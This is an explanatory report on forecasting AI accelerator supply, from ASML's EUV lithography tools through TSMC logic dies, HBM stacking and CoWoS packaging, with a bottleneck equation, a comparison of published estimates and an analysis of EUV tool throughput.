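# Modelling AI chip supply: from EUV lithography tools to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

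## What an AI chip is made of and who makes the parts

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. The finished product is a package that holds many pieces of silicon. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the data and feed it to them. A handful of companies make these parts, so the number of AI chips that can be produced in a year depends on how much each company can make. A model of AI chip supply uses estimates of the equipment at each stage of production to estimate the number of finished chips.

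The research group Epoch AI tracks these parts for the four largest US designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names very few suppliers for each. With the toolmaker at the top and testing at the end, the chain looks like this:

1. EUV lithography tools, the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon: ASML, in the Netherlands.
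2. Logic dies: TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer.
3. Memory dies and the HBM stacks built from them: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.
4. CoWoS packaging, which joins logic and memory: TSMC.
5. Final assembly and testing: TSMC and contract firms that specialise in this work.

An AI chip's logic and memory are made in parallel and then packaged together. Nvidia's B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, is a good example because by the end of 2025 it made up almost two-thirds of the AI GPUs Nvidia sold.

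### Printing the logic dies

The B300 starts as a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. A chip factory, or fab, prints the same design many times across the wafer, layer by layer, and the wafer is then sawn into rectangles called dies. According to Nvidia, the B300 has two logic dies, which together carry 208 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Each die is about as large as a lithography tool can print. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel gives the limit for a single die as 26 by 33 mm in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Nvidia wanted a bigger processor than that, so it places two dies side by side and links them so closely that software treats them as a single GPU.

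Every layer goes through much the same cycle, described in ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. The fab deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography tool projects the layer's pattern onto the resist from a mask, which works like a stencil. The fab bakes and develops the resist, etches away the material left unprotected, sometimes fires ions into the silicon to change its electrical properties, and strips off the remaining resist. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, so starting more wafers today does not increase this month's supply of chips.

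A node is one generation of this manufacturing process. TSMC calls its recent nodes N5, N3 and N2. A smaller number means a newer process that packs transistors more densely, though the number no longer measures any feature on the chip. TSMC makes the B300's dies on a process called 4NP. Nvidia's customers often hear it described as "4 nanometre", but Epoch AI's *Methodology* places it in the N5 family, so a model should count B300 dies against TSMC's N5 output.

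Some dies on each wafer do not work, because a speck of dust or a slightly misplaced line can ruin them. The share that passes testing is called the yield. Larger dies have lower yields because each has more area where a flaw can land, which is a disadvantage for designs like the B300 that use the largest dies possible. Memory stacks and finished packages also have yields, but they fail for different reasons.

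### Why one company sells every EUV tool

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography tools, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nm or more, print most layers of an advanced chip. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools use 13.5 nm light, whose shorter wavelength can draw finer lines, so fabs keep them for the most intricate layers. A fab can sometimes get a similar result from DUV by splitting one layer across several exposures, each with its own mask, but this adds steps and chances for error compared with EUV, which may need only one exposure. An EUV pass is one exposure of a whole wafer by an EUV tool, and the EUV tool time a wafer uses is counted in passes.

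EUV light is difficult to make. In an ASML machine, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger pulse turns it into plasma, which gives off the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of the lenses used in older machines. ZEISS, the German company that makes the mirrors, takes months to build each one from more than 100 layers, each a few nanometres thick. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high.

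*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the technology, traces it to a Japanese researcher who projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. National laboratories in the United States also worked on it with chipmakers' support, and Japan ran its own industrial programmes. ASML started its programme in 1997, joined the American effort two years later, and shipped its first production system in 2013. The first consumer product with an EUV-made chip, a Samsung phone, went on sale only in 2019. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and bought Cymer, the Californian firm that developed the light source. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, its main customers, paid for part of the work and took stakes in the company.

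A competitor to ASML would need to reproduce its suppliers as well as its machine, including Zeiss for optics, the German firm Trumpf for lasers, and thousands of smaller companies behind them. China is the most serious candidate. Patel expects it to have working EUV tools by 2030 but doubts that it will be able to make many by then, given that ASML took years to get from a working machine to one that fabs could rely on. A forecast that ends in 2030 can reasonably treat ASML as the only source of EUV tools.

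### Making and stacking the memory

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the ordinary working memory of phones, PCs and servers. Memory makers produce it on 300 mm wafers using the same kind of cycle that TSMC uses for logic, but in separate fabs with a different mix of equipment. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies connected by vertical wires that run through the silicon. The stack sits on a base die that manages the data going in and out.

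TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart to study them, removed one of these stacks from a B300 and examined it in cross-section. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes twelve 24-gigabit DRAM dies on top of a base die, for a total of 36 gigabytes per stack. This matches Nvidia's specification of eight stacks and 288 gigabytes of memory per chip. One B300 therefore contains 96 DRAM dies, eight base dies and two logic dies, or 106 pieces of silicon. A single bad die or connection can spoil a whole stack, so stacking has its own yield in addition to that of the DRAM.

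Micron made the stack that TechInsights opened. This is physical evidence that Nvidia now buys from a third supplier, in a market that SK Hynix and Samsung used to dominate.

AI chips use HBM, even though ordinary DRAM is cheaper and easier to make, because it has more bandwidth, meaning it can move more data to and from the processor each second. An AI model's weights have to flow into the logic dies continually, and the dies do no work while they wait for data. All the connections to memory leave through the edges of the die, where space is short. In Patel's comparison, a stack of HBM4, the generation after the B300's HBM3E, can move about 2.5 terabytes a second along 11 to 13 mm of edge. Ordinary DDR5 memory in the same space would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, about a twentieth as much at best. An accelerator with ordinary DRAM is possible, and Patel concedes that it would yield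 more memory per wafer, but much of its expensive logic would sit idle.

### Joining the parts

The two logic dies and eight HBM stacks need many thousands of very short connections, more than a conventional package can carry. TSMC connects them through an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring underneath them. It calls the process chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), after the order in which the parts are joined.

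Before packaging starts, the logic wafers are tested and sawn into dies, which Epoch AI estimates takes one to four weeks. The HBM must also be ready by then, because it goes onto the interposer together with the logic. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the original form of CoWoS. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, which contain copper wiring but no transistors. Machines place logic dies and HBM stacks that have passed their tests onto this wafer, an oven melts the solder that holds them, and resin fills the gaps. TSMC then grinds the underside of the wafer until it is about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which exposes the vertical connections inside. It cuts the wafer into individual packages and solders each one to a substrate, a small board that supplies the chip with power and connects it to the rest of the server.

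The B300 uses CoWoS-L, a newer variant suited to larger packages. TSMC's *CoWoS®* page describes its interposer as moulded material with small silicon bridges embedded where the wiring must be densest, instead of a single large sheet of silicon. The order of the steps is the same.

Packaging, final assembly and testing take roughly another eight weeks. A failure this late is expensive because manufacturers usually scrap the whole package, including dies and memory stacks that worked before packaging. Each percentage point of packaging yield lost therefore wastes logic and memory as well as packaging capacity.

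### How the stages depend on each other

A chip that lacks one component cannot ship. Suppose that in one quarter TSMC has logic dies for 100 accelerators and packaging capacity for 90, while the memory makers deliver enough HBM for 70. Nvidia gets 70 accelerators. The spare dies go into stock and may be useful later, but more logic wafers would not have increased that quarter's output. A supply model therefore has to estimate every stage separately, because even a confident estimate of logic wafers can be a poor predictor of the number of finished chips.

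The logic and memory branches are also connected because both buy the same machines from ASML. ASML sells its NXE:3800E for making both 2 nm logic and leading-edge DRAM, and it reported that DRAM makers in particular increased their use of EUV in 2025. When tools are scarce, SK Hynix has to wait longer if one goes to TSMC instead. Buyers already seem to take this into account. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV tools. Patel points out that nobody can quickly turn a logic fab into a DRAM fab, or the reverse, so a tool tends to stay in the branch that bought it and the two branches compete mostly for new ones.

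DRAM depends on EUV less than logic does, and some of it is made without EUV. The Micron stack that TechInsights examined contains 1β-generation DRAM, which Micron makes with DUV alone, whereas SK Hynix and Samsung adopted EUV sooner. Their shared use of EUV tools also matters to logic and DRAM output only if fabs are short of tools, and Patel thinks the memory makers' immediate problem is a shortage of buildings. They built few new fabs while memory prices were low, and have nowhere to install more equipment until late 2027 or 2028.

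### Which stages serve only AI

Phones, PCs and networking equipment use leading-edge logic from the same TSMC factories as AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four big AI chip designers took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, and that Apple probably used more N3 wafers than all four combined. By contrast, almost all HBM and CoWoS goes into AI chips.

This affects how quickly supply can respond to demand. Nvidia can get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers for existing lines, but almost all the other buyers of CoWoS are AI chip designers, and total output rises only when TSMC installs more packaging equipment. For this reason, Epoch AI describes logic as a softer constraint than HBM or packaging in those two years.

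That cushion is shrinking. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's N3 node, so Nvidia will compete for more of the newest wafers. Patel argues that phones and PCs have no more capacity to give up, now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. This is probably too strong for memory, because in the same interview he says that consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand, and predicts that rising prices will cut phone sales sharply and release DRAM for AI.

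Memory belongs to both groups. HBM is a product for AI, but the DRAM inside it comes from factories that also supply phones and PCs. A memory maker can shift wafers from phone memory to HBM within limits, and will do so if the price is high enough. It also needs equipment to stack the dies, and it can't divert that equipment from phone memory, which doesn't use it. A model of HBM supply has to track both the shared wafers and the dedicated stacking lines.

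## Choosing what the model predicts and how it is structured

A modeller has to decide what the model should predict, over what period and for which chips, before collecting figures on wafers, memory stacks or packaging lines. These choices determine which data are useful and which published estimates can be used to check the model.

### The unit of output

The simplest unit is the finished chip. It suits a supply model because each type of chip uses parts in fixed amounts. A B300, for example, needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, whatever its price. But a chip count doesn't measure computing power. Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled. Counts also depend on what is considered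 a chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI counts these as 3 million, because Huang counted the two dies in each package separately.

Epoch AI adds different chips together by converting them into H100-equivalents. It compares each chip's maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, with that of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. The result measures raw computing power well but is a poor guide to the parts used. For example, Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of 80, so it counts as about one H100-equivalent even though it uses three-quarters more HBM.

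The unit can also understate how useful new chips are. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also accounts for memory and for communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

AI companies tend to announce their plans in gigawatts, so a supply forecast in gigawatts is easy to compare with targets such as the gigawatt a week that OpenAI's Sam Altman wants in 2030. A gigawatt of AI chips is the number of chips, with their supporting silicon, that fills one gigawatt of data centre capacity. But newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing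 capacity grew about fourfold each year. A forecast in gigawatts therefore needs to include the chip generation so that readers can tell how much computing capacity it represents.

Dollar figures are the easiest to find because companies report them, but they mix price with quantity. If memory makers raise their prices, the market can grow in dollars even when they ship no more chips. Epoch AI puts the 2025 HBM market at $35 billion and gives a general price range of $10 to $20 per gigabyte. That $35 billion would buy enough HBM for about 12 million B300s at the lower price, but only about 6 million at the higher price.

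The safest approach is to calculate in chips of each type and convert to other measures at the end. The sales table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* uses this format, listing units, H100-equivalents, watts and dollars side by side.

### Period, place and coverage

A quarter is a sensible time step because TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers report results quarterly, and because annual figures can hide a brief shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the four big US designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second. The figure for the whole year was about 87%.

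Quarterly estimates are less reliable than annual ones because a small mistake about when a factory used a part can put it in the wrong quarter. Epoch AI therefore has more confidence in its annual totals. A modeller can calculate by quarter but judge the results mainly by year. Nvidia's quarters also need converting to calendar quarters, since its fiscal year ends in late January. Published packaging capacities are usually monthly rates at the end of a year, so multiplying one by twelve overstates what a growing factory made that year.

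The model also needs a rule for when a chip counts as output. In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Epoch AI estimates that this left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s it could not sell. Those chips had already used wafers, memory and packaging, so a supply model should count them in the quarter when Nvidia's suppliers finished them, even though they do not appear in sales figures.

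The best geographic boundary for the model is the production chain, because a GPU uses the same TSMC capacity whether it ends up in Texas or Malaysia. This boundary excludes chips that China makes for itself, which need a separate model. Chinese fabs have no EUV tools and have to print their advanced dies with DUV, so a model that starts from the number of EUV tools would wrongly predict that Huawei makes no AI chips. A model of Chinese production would start from DUV tools and allow for the extra exposures each wafer needs and for different yields.

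It would also need an estimate of China's memory stockpile. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Samsung exported about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect. The stockpile links the two models, because any stack sold to China reduces the supply available to everyone else.

Leaving China's own chips out of the main model reduces its accuracy only slightly for now. The think tank IFP expected Chinese output to equal only 1–4% of US production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. The evidence on Chinese output is also thin. Epoch AI bases its Huawei counts on outside analysts' estimates, with no reported chip revenue to support them.

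A forecast of the main chain should include an "other" chip type, however rough, in addition to the biggest designers. Otherwise it will attribute the other designers' share of memory and packaging to Nvidia. Epoch AI models only the biggest designers, which leaves out Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, among others. Their use falls into a residual, the estimated supply of a component minus the use attributed to the modelled designers. The residual also contains idle capacity and error, so it doesn't measure the missing companies' chips.

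### The minimum equation

For a single type of chip, the calculation at the centre of the model is short:

**Output = the minimum, over all components, of (supply available to AI × yield ÷ amount needed per chip)**

Each component limits the number of chips that can be finished, and the lowest limit is the output. "Yield" here has to mean the share of a component that survives every remaining step, including packaging. Epoch AI's formulas count packaging losses in the same way.

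The table shows one quarter's supply for a hypothetical chip with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The figures are round numbers, and the packaging yield is 90%. A packaging slot is room for one chip on an interposer wafer.

| Component | Supply for AI | Share that works before packaging | Share that survives packaging | Needed per chip | Chips possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 600,000 | 80% | 90% | 2 | 216,000 |
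| HBM stacks | 1,600,000 | 90% | 90% | 8 | 162,000 |
| Packaging slots | 200,000 | – | 90% | 1 | 180,000 |

HBM supply limits output to 162,000 chips, so more logic or packaging would not raise the total. 20% more HBM would be enough for 194,400 chips, but packaging would limit output to 180,000.

Packaging yield affects output even though packaging capacity is not the limit. If yield rose from 90% to 95%, fewer memory stacks would be scrapped and output would rise to 171,000 chips. A modeller who applied packaging losses only to the packaging row would wrongly conclude that there was enough HBM for 180,000 chips.

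Because the inputs are uncertain, taking the minimum of the best guesses for each component overestimates average output. Suppose logic and HBM could each support either 80 or 120 chips, with equal odds and independently of each other. Each averages 100, but output reaches 120 only when both are high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 80, so average output is 90. The usual remedy is to draw a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculate the result, and repeat. Epoch AI does this 10,000 times to get the ranges around its estimates.

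### Where the equation breaks down

The equation assumes that every chip has the same recipe, but real chips have different recipes. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers in 2026, TSMC could use those wafers to make either about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7.

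The extra TPUs and the extra Rubins would also need different amounts of memory. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists 192 gigabytes of HBM for the TPU v7, while Rubin has 288. The extra TPUs would need about 288 million gigabytes in total and the extra Rubins about 202 million, so HBM supply might limit output of the TPUs but not of the Rubins.

With several chip types, the model replaces the single minimum with one limit per component. The sum of (number of chips × amount needed per chip ÷ yield) across all types cannot exceed the supply of that component available to AI. Many combinations of chips satisfy these limits, so the modeller has to add a rule for choosing among them. One option is to fix the mix from known orders, which lets the original equation work with an average recipe. Another is to assume that capacity goes to the chips that earn the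 most per wafer.

"Supply available to AI" is also hard to determine, because AI chips share inputs with other products. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures include the accelerators, ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centres. Logic and DRAM both use EUV tools, so a model must not count the same tool for both.

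The supplies also influence one another. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, because idle packaging lines would waste money. It is therefore reasonable to model a rise in logic supply with packaging held fixed over a single quarter, but not over three years, because TSMC would build more packaging capacity in that time.

Finally, the equation omits parts left over from earlier quarters. In the toy example, logic dies for 54,000 chips remain at the end of the quarter. Suppose the next quarter brings enough new logic for 216,000 chips, HBM for 230,000 and packaging for 250,000. The equation gives an output of 216,000 chips, but the leftover dies raise the correct figure to 230,000. Tracking the stock of each part fixes this, with closing stock equal to opening stock plus new supply minus use. This works for dies and memory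 stacks but not for packaging capacity, because unused time on a packaging line can't be saved for later.

### Three existing approaches

Three efforts to measure AI chip supply are worth knowing before building another: Patel's calculation from EUV tools to gigawatts, Epoch AI's accounts of the components used in known chips, and SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*.

| | Patel | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis |
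|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How many gigawatts of AI chips could the world's EUV tools support by 2030? | What share of each component did the main AI chips use? | How many of each chip will ship, and where does capacity fall short? |
| Starts from | ASML's tools | Chip sales and inventories | Capacity orders and shipments |
| Chips covered | Rubin stands in for all | Those of four US designers | More than 85, from 22 vendors |
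| Period | To 2030 | 2024 and 2025, by quarter | 2021 to 2030, by quarter |
| Access | Arithmetic public, most inputs unsourced | Method and data free to reuse | Paid licence |

Patel works forward from wafers per gigawatt, EUV passes per wafer and passes per tool to get about three and a half tools per gigawatt. Anyone can repeat the calculation and change a number they doubt. It is simple because it uses one recipe and one constraint, with no separate limit for memory stacking or packaging. Patel also assumes that every tool is used for AI, which he says is untrue and which makes the estimate of AI capacity too high. Ignoring improvements in tool speed makes the estimate too low. The model is best read as a rough ceiling on AI capacity for the end of the decade, and it can't be used to predict how many chips Nvidia will have next spring.

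Epoch AI uses the minimum equation in reverse, working from chip output back to component use. It estimates how many chips each designer made, mostly from revenue, with adjustments for production delays and unsold stock. It then multiplies these counts by the wafers, packaging and memory needed per chip, and compares the results with separate estimates of total supply. This can show which component was tightest in a past quarter, but it does not forecast, and errors in the per-chip figures directly affect the estimates of component use.

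SemiAnalysis, which Patel runs, counts every chip in two ways. One count uses orders for wafers and packaging and the memory makers' production plans to work out how many chips could be built. The other tracks actual shipments. SemiAnalysis then reconciles the two and looks for constraints in the gap between them. This is in principle the strongest design of the three, since comparing the counts can reveal mistakes in either, but only customers can see whether the counts are as independent as SemiAnalysis says. The public gets selected results in articles such as Chiam and colleagues'. Because Patel's ratios and these articles come from the same firm, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

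An open forecast to 2030 can work forward from tools, as Patel's does, with separate limits for memory and packaging. Modellers can then test it on past years against Epoch AI's accounts, and use SemiAnalysis's published figures where no company reports a number.

### Grading the evidence

Company filings are the best evidence, because auditors check the annual accounts and false statements carry legal penalties, but they rarely contain the number a modeller wants. Nvidia reports revenue from computing products but not how many chips of each type it sold, and TSMC breaks down its revenue by node but not its wafer shipments. The revenue totals are reliable, but dividing them among products or converting them into units requires assumptions that no auditor has checked.

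Executives' statements about unit sales are looser, as Huang's figure of 6 million GPUs shows, but they can still be far better than estimates inferred from other data. Epoch AI first estimated production of Amazon's Trainium2 chip from the data centres that used it. When Amazon disclosed volumes, Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million.

Analyst reports come next, and they are much more useful when they explain their methods. JP Morgan estimates that Broadcom, which manages TPU production for Google, used 70,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024. Epoch AI estimates 51,000 for TPUs. Chips that Broadcom handles for other customers may explain part of the gap, but Epoch AI cannot tell because JP Morgan has not published its method.

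Supply-chain rumour is the weakest kind of evidence, and packaging estimates depend on it heavily because TSMC does not directly disclose its CoWoS capacity. In July 2023, 3D InCites' *IFTLE 563 Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* (2023) repeated reports that TSMC planned to reach 14,500 to 16,600 wafers per month by the end of 2024. Epoch AI now uses 35,000 to 40,000 for that date. The reports may have been accurate at the time, and TSMC may have raised its plan later as orders grew, but a forecast based on them would have been too low by more than half.

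Current figures have the same uncertainty. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* gives 140,000 wafers per month for the end of 2026, which it describes as TSMC's own target, whereas Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 from trade reports.

Sources that agree may have a common origin. SemiWiki, an industry website, supplies some of Epoch AI's figures for total CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI also cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of that capacity to support its results, so the match is weaker confirmation than agreement with an independent source would be. A modeller should trace each number to its earliest source, count repeated versions once, and give it a range that reflects its grade. Reported revenue for a whole division needs almost no range, while a rumoured capacity two years ahead may need one that runs from half the figure to more than double.

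## Counting EUV tools and the wafers they can expose

This stage of the supply chain has unusually good data because one company sells every EUV tool and publishes the number sold each year. Modellers can therefore count the tools fairly exactly. But nobody publishes how many wafers the tools expose in working fabs, so modellers have to estimate each tool's output, and most of the uncertainty at this stage comes from that estimate.

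### ASML's delivery figures

ASML makes two kinds of EUV tool. The standard low-NA tools, called NXE, have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33. The newer high-NA tools, called EXE, have an NA of 0.55. A higher NA means the optics gather light from a wider angle, which lets the tool print finer lines. Chipmakers have only just begun to use high-NA tools in production, so for the next few years the model depends mainly on low-NA tools.

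The figures for 2024 and 2025 below come from ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report for 2025. The later figures come from company statements in July 2026.

| Year | Low-NA tools | High-NA tools | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | Sold |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | Sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | 4–5 | Forecast |
| 2027 | about 85 | not given | Planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | not given | Under study |

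ASML counts a tool as sold when it recognises the revenue, whereas its forecast for 2026 is for shipments. So a tool shipped in December may not appear in the sales figures until the following year. This can move a few tools from one year to the next, but it hardly affects a total over several years.

ASML's quarterly press releases are easier to misread. They report "new lithography systems sold", which came to 67, 86 and 113 in the first three quarters of 2026, but most of these are DUV tools. In 2025 ASML sold 327 lithography tools, of which only 48 were EUV. The total fell 22% from 418 the year before while EUV sales rose 9%, so it is a poor guide to EUV sales. The front of the same annual report gives a third count, 535 systems, apparently because ASML includes its measurement and inspection machines.

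Dividing EUV revenue by the price per tool gives a rough estimate of how many of each quarter's tools are EUV. ASML's EUV systems brought in €3.8 billion in the second quarter, according to Statementdog's transcript of the July investor call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). At Patel's price of $300 to $400 million per tool, that would be about 11 to 14 of the 86 tools. The same calculation would have given too few tools for 2025, because ASML upgraded many NXE:3800E tools after delivery that year and recorded a substantial part of its EUV revenue under "installed base" instead of system sales.

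### How firm the plans are

In July ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 low-NA tools in 2026, was planning to add 30% for 2027, and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Those increases give the table's figures of 85 tools for 2027 and 110 for 2028. Three months earlier, ASML (2026) had expected at least 60 tools in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027.

Demand has risen even faster. On the July call, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the planned capacity would meet demand, though customers were still revising their requests. By October he was saying that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML is now looking for ways to exceed the second 30% increase, and some customers have asked about ordering tools for 2029 and 2030.

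A forecast can therefore assume that ASML will sell every low-NA tool it makes, at least through 2028. The range for 2027 should be narrow, because by July ASML had nearly all the orders it needed and had already begun to raise output. The 2028 figure is less certain. ASML would still make about 85 tools that year without the second increase, and might make 120 or more if it found the extra capacity it is looking for.

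In a well-known forecast from March 2026, Patel expected about 70 tools in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if suppliers expanded very aggressively. His figure for 2026 agrees with ASML's if his includes high-NA tools. But under its plans, ASML may reach his end-of-decade figure in 2028.

### What limits ASML's output

The supply of EUV tools is limited more by how quickly ASML can build them than by their price. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion, and that the EUV tools needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion. Chip buyers could therefore pay much more for the tools without greatly changing the total cost. But ASML can't use that money to increase production quickly, because it depends on a few suppliers with long production times and very specialised staff.

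Zeiss's mirrors are the tightest of these supplies. According to James (2026), in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, ASML named the capacity of Carl Zeiss SMT, Zeiss's chip-equipment division, as a limit on its output in its annual report for 2025. Patel thinks each tool contains about 18 mirrors, so 65 tools would need about 1,170 and 110 tools almost 2,000. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make these mirrors, and new staff would take a long time to train.

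New buildings also take years to complete. Zeiss broke ground on an expansion in Oberkochen in May 2022 and moved into the first new building in July 2026. The whole project adds about 25,000 square metres for production and related work, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). A similar project begun today would open at the end of 2030, too late to affect a forecast that ends that year.

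Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026) reported in August that Frank Rohmund, the head of Zeiss's chip division, is confident the company can meet demand. He said so before ASML announced that its own supply would fall short, and Zeiss has good reason to reassure its largest customer. Recent experience with DUV tools is less encouraging. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion tools, the most advanced kind of DUV tool, than customers turned out to want, so ASML's immersion sales were weak in the first half of 2026. Zeiss evidently needs many months' notice, so the number of tools ASML tells it to prepare for in one year largely determines how many ASML can ship in the next.

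Other parts of the machine have similar constraints. Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, another American site makes the stage that moves the mask, and European factories make the stage that moves the wafer. Patel argues that suppliers throughout the chain add less capacity than their customers request because they remember past slumps, so the shortfall grows from one supplier to the next. ASML's plans suggest that this caution is fading, but earlier restraint still limits output.

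ASML says it can achieve both 30% increases in its existing buildings. It assembles tools in enclosed clean bays called cabins, and is freeing some of them for production by moving prototypes and research tools elsewhere. ASML is also trying to shorten the time each tool spends in a cabin, and is asking suppliers to do the same with their own equipment. Output can rise this quickly because ASML and its suppliers had already invested in the parts that take longest to make.

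Beyond that, ASML will need more room. It began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September 2026 and expects to finish the first phase in 2029, according to Xinhua's *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand* (2026). Most of the staff will move there from other ASML sites, so the campus will not by itself add many trained workers. A model should assume it has no effect on tool output before 2029 and only a small one in its first year.

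### From tools to passes

Once the number of tools is known, the calculation of capacity is short:

**EUV passes per year = tools × wafers per hour × 8,760 × availability**

Patel uses 75 wafers an hour per tool and 90% availability, which is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which a tool is fit to run. One tool makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 591,300 passes a year. He puts the installed base across all chipmakers at 250 to 300 tools, which gives 148 to 177 million passes a year.

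Patel's 75 wafers an hour looks very low beside ASML's specifications. ASML rates the NXE:3800E, its current main model, at 230 wafers an hour and the older NXE:3600D at 160. It plans 260 for the next model, the NXE:3800F, and 330 by 2031. At 230 wafers an hour and the same availability, one tool would make 1.8 million passes a year, three times Patel's figure.

EUV tools in real fabs process wafers much more slowly than their rated speed, in large part because many production layers need a higher exposure dose than the rating assumes. Photoresist needs a certain dose, which is the light energy it receives per unit of area. Each EUV photon carries a lot of energy, so a given dose contains relatively few photons. On the finest features, chance alone can leave a spot with too few, which can cause a defect. Fabs raise the dose to make such defects rarer, but the tool then has to scan each wafer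 more slowly.

Setup takes time too. Operators change and align masks between jobs and expose test wafers that never become chips. They also strip and re-expose wafers that fail inspection, which uses a second pass for the same layer. At other times the tool is ready but idle because the machine that coats wafers with resist has stopped or the next batch has not arrived. Availability does not capture this idle time, so the hourly rate has to account for it. Subtracting it again elsewhere would count it twice.

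ASML's roadmap allows a rough estimate of the combined effect. The 330-wafer target relies on a 1,000-watt light source, and Patel puts today's sources at about 500 watts.

1. At 230 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 15.7 seconds. At 330, it takes 10.9 seconds.
2. If doubling the power halves the exposure time and changes nothing else, today's 15.7 seconds consist of about 9.5 seconds of exposure and 6.2 of handling.
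3. A layer that needs twice the dose takes 19 seconds to expose and 6.2 to handle, which cuts the rate to 143 wafers an hour.
4. If the fab loses a quarter of the remaining time to setup, test wafers and waiting, it gets about 107 wafers an hour.

The doubled dose and the lost quarter are illustrative assumptions, and real values vary by layer and fab. Applying them to the older 3600D, with the same handling time, gives about 70 wafers an hour. Patel's figure of 75 is plausible for the older tools but probably too low for the ones ASML ships now.

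The best test of these rates is a fab's actual production. A modeller who knows how many wafers a fab completed, how many passes each needed and how many tools the fab had can calculate the effective rate by dividing total passes by tool-hours. Few fabs disclose all three figures, so a range of 60 to 120 wafers an hour, weighted towards the upper half for new tools, reflects the uncertainty better than a single number.

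### Faster tools and upgrades

Because newer tools are faster, wafer capacity grows more than the number of tools does. On the July call, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the 2027 shipments would include 30% more tools than the 2026 shipments and add about 45% more wafer capacity. ASML is still shipping some of the slower D models in 2026, but expects to run out of them around the end of the year and to ship mainly 3800Es in 2027, with a few 3800Fs.

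Dassen's two percentages are consistent with the rated speeds. If 30% more tools provide 45% more capacity, the average new tool must be about 12% faster. If nearly all of the 2027 tools expose 230 wafers an hour, the 2026 average would be about 206. A 2026 mix of about one-third D models at 160 and two-thirds 3800Es would give that average.

Tools already in fabs are also getting faster. ASML sells upgrades for every version of its low-NA tools. Many of these upgrades are mainly software, so customers gain speed with little downtime, according to ASML (2026). The company does not disclose how much capacity the upgrades add. Its installed-base revenue reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure includes routine servicing and can't be converted into wafers.

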